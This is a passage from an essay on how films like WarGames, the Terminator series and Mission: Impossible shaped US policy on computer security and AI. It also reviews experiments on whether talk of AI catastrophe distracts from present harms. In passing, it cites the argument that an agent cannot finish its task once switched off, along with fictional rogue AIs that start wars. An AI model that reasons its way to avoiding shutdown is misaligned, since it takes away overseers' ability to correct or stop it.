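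If many people fear AI because they have seen films about it, the number of people who fear it is weaker evidence of danger. This weakens arguments that rely on opinion polls, but not arguments whose premises come from elsewhere, such as the argument that an agent can't finish its task once somebody has switched it off.

Carafano also gives two arguments that don't involve vampires. He says that as problems get bigger, the number of possibilities a machine must consider grows exponentially, so a problem as large as fighting humanity would overwhelm it. But capable planners, including human generals, don't consider every possibility. Chess programs beat the best players while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. He also says that computers can only follow algorithms, while human brains may solve problems without them. Even if that is true of brains, a machine could be dangerous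 without thinking as people do. Carafano concludes that if AI destroys humanity, it will be because people made mistakes in using it. Many researchers who worry about misalignment would partly agree, but they expect the mistakes to come from the people who train it.

People can dismiss an argument by labelling it, without answering it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who say that their work will destroy the world, and complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to answer. The complaint is reasonable, since the literature is scattered, but calling the arguments "stories" adds nothing to it.

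### Films in the White House

A film can usefully prompt a question if somebody then looks for real evidence. Ronald Reagan did this in June 1983, according to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), which is based on interviews with participants and documents from Reagan's presidential library. Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly causes a nuclear war. At a meeting about arms control the next Wednesday, Reagan described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, his most senior military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

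Vessey could answer quickly because specialists had been worried for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation research institute, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer. He had also advised the writers of *WarGames*, who assumed the military kept its computers off the public telephone network and asked him whether their plot was plausible. Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The president therefore heard Ware's warning through the film, after Ware had not managed to reach him directly.

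Government records partly support Kaplan's account. In a note attached to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a CIA officer wrote that a working group had first met on 29 August 1983 to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. That was twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. The officer added that the new draft also covered "automated information systems", meaning computers, and that this significantly changed its scope. Both the date and the change are what one would expect if the president had recently asked about hackers.

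But the note doesn't mention the film, and neither does the published text of the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, prepared the working group's first draft. It had its own reasons to include computers, since it stood to gain a larger role.

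The film's influence on Congress is harder to separate from work already under way. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) credits the film with helping to bring about an anti-hacking law, and reports that members of Congress watched clips from it at hearings. But the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a September 1982 hearing on a bill to protect computer systems, more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. The film probably made an existing concern more urgent. Congress later overrode Reagan's directive because it had put the NSA in charge of securing private computers as well as government ones.

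*WarGames* features both a hacker and an AI that nearly starts a war because it treats the war as a game. Reagan asked about the hacker, and his directive deals with interception and unauthorised access. It contains nothing about a machine acting on its own, so although this is the best-documented case of a film about dangerous AI influencing policy, the influence did not come from fear of AI.

Reagan asked his staff to answer the question he took from *WarGames*, but on missile defence he took much of the answer from science fiction writers, with worse results. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. New America reports that he borrowed language for the speech from a council led by two science fiction writers, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, and hardly consulted his own experts. The government spent billions of dollars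 and got very little in return. Reynolds (2023) recalls in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that David Parnas, a member of the project's computing panel, resigned in 1985 because he didn't trust the project's software, which included elements of AI.

The evidence is much weaker for Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023) mention in *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report, that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The Entity, a rogue AI, sinks a submarine in the film's opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that if he "hadn't already been concerned", the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. Two days after that report, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.

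Reed's remark doesn't support that, because it implies that Biden was already concerned. He had met civil society groups about AI in San Francisco in June, before the film reached cinemas in July, and his cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed the subject at two meetings. Boak and O'Brien also report more direct influences on parts of the order. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program could imitate someone's voice from three seconds of recording, which led him to prioritize labels for AI-generated content. The film may have added to his alarm, but nobody has identified a provision of the order that he would have left out if he hadn't seen it.

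### The Pentagon's Terminators

Reynolds focuses on how American defence officials use science fiction to explain AI. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the armed forces, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum", his term for the problem of giving a machine the power to kill without knowing what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people, even if the decisions are bad.

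Selva and Work used the same film to describe different dangers. Selva was worried about a machine that its owners don't understand, which is close to the danger in the film. Work was worried about an enemy's weapons. If those weapons obey the enemy, the danger is human misuse, and the usual response is to build similar weapons quickly. In the films, a government that does this ends up with Skynet. Reynolds warns that talk of Terminators can encourage such an arms race by leading people to imagine a war in which only the other side has them.

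He also thinks it draws attention away from duller uses of AI that already affect who lives and dies. The software company Palantir has said that its programs help Ukraine choose targets, and the Pentagon's Project Maven uses AI to process and analyse data for military decisions. Reynolds doesn't reject fiction altogether, since invented scenarios can help planners escape fixed habits of thought. New America reports that military academies teach the war novel *Ghost Fleet*.

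Some officials have had the opposite problem. General John Shanahan told Congress that people needed to believe military AI was real "and not just science fiction". He was trying to prevent Carafano's mistake of assuming that something familiar from films must be imaginary.

These quotations show how officials talk, but not that the films changed what anyone bought or built. An official may mention a famous film only because the audience will recognise it.

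### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Reynolds's worry about duller uses of AI is one version of a common complaint that talk of future AI disasters distracts from present problems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess such risks. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* feared that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from pressing issues. One pointed out that a danger isn't necessarily the greatest just because vivid thought experiments make it easy to talk about.

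Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

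If the charge were right, people who read about catastrophe should have cared less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the charge. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points.

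In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

The authors had no obvious wish to defend warnings of extinction. When Hoes announced the result on social media, she said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* fairly objects to that label but accepts the finding. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

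She is right to be careful, because the participants answered immediately after reading five headlines, which is a weak imitation of years of news coverage. The main questions also let them give every danger a high score, whereas governments have limited budgets and parliaments have limited time. If a committee can hold ten hearings a year and holds three on extinction, it has seven left for everything else, even if every member worries about bias as much as before.

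Critics can therefore accept the experiments and still make a different version of the charge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential programmes for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It adds that treating AI as a person may make imagined machines seem more vivid, though nobody has established how much this matters.

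*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms. Some critics say that such talk makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and attention that could have gone to those harms. The paper suggests more simply that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives may distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

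Testing whether warnings of extinction divert institutions from present harms would require comparing how governments and funders divided their money and time before and after such warnings became common. Biden's executive order on AI is at least one case where policy addressed both concerns. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and it also covered privacy, civil rights and workers. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to include the harms they cared about, so the order may have covered both more because of their lobbying than because the two concerns naturally fit together.
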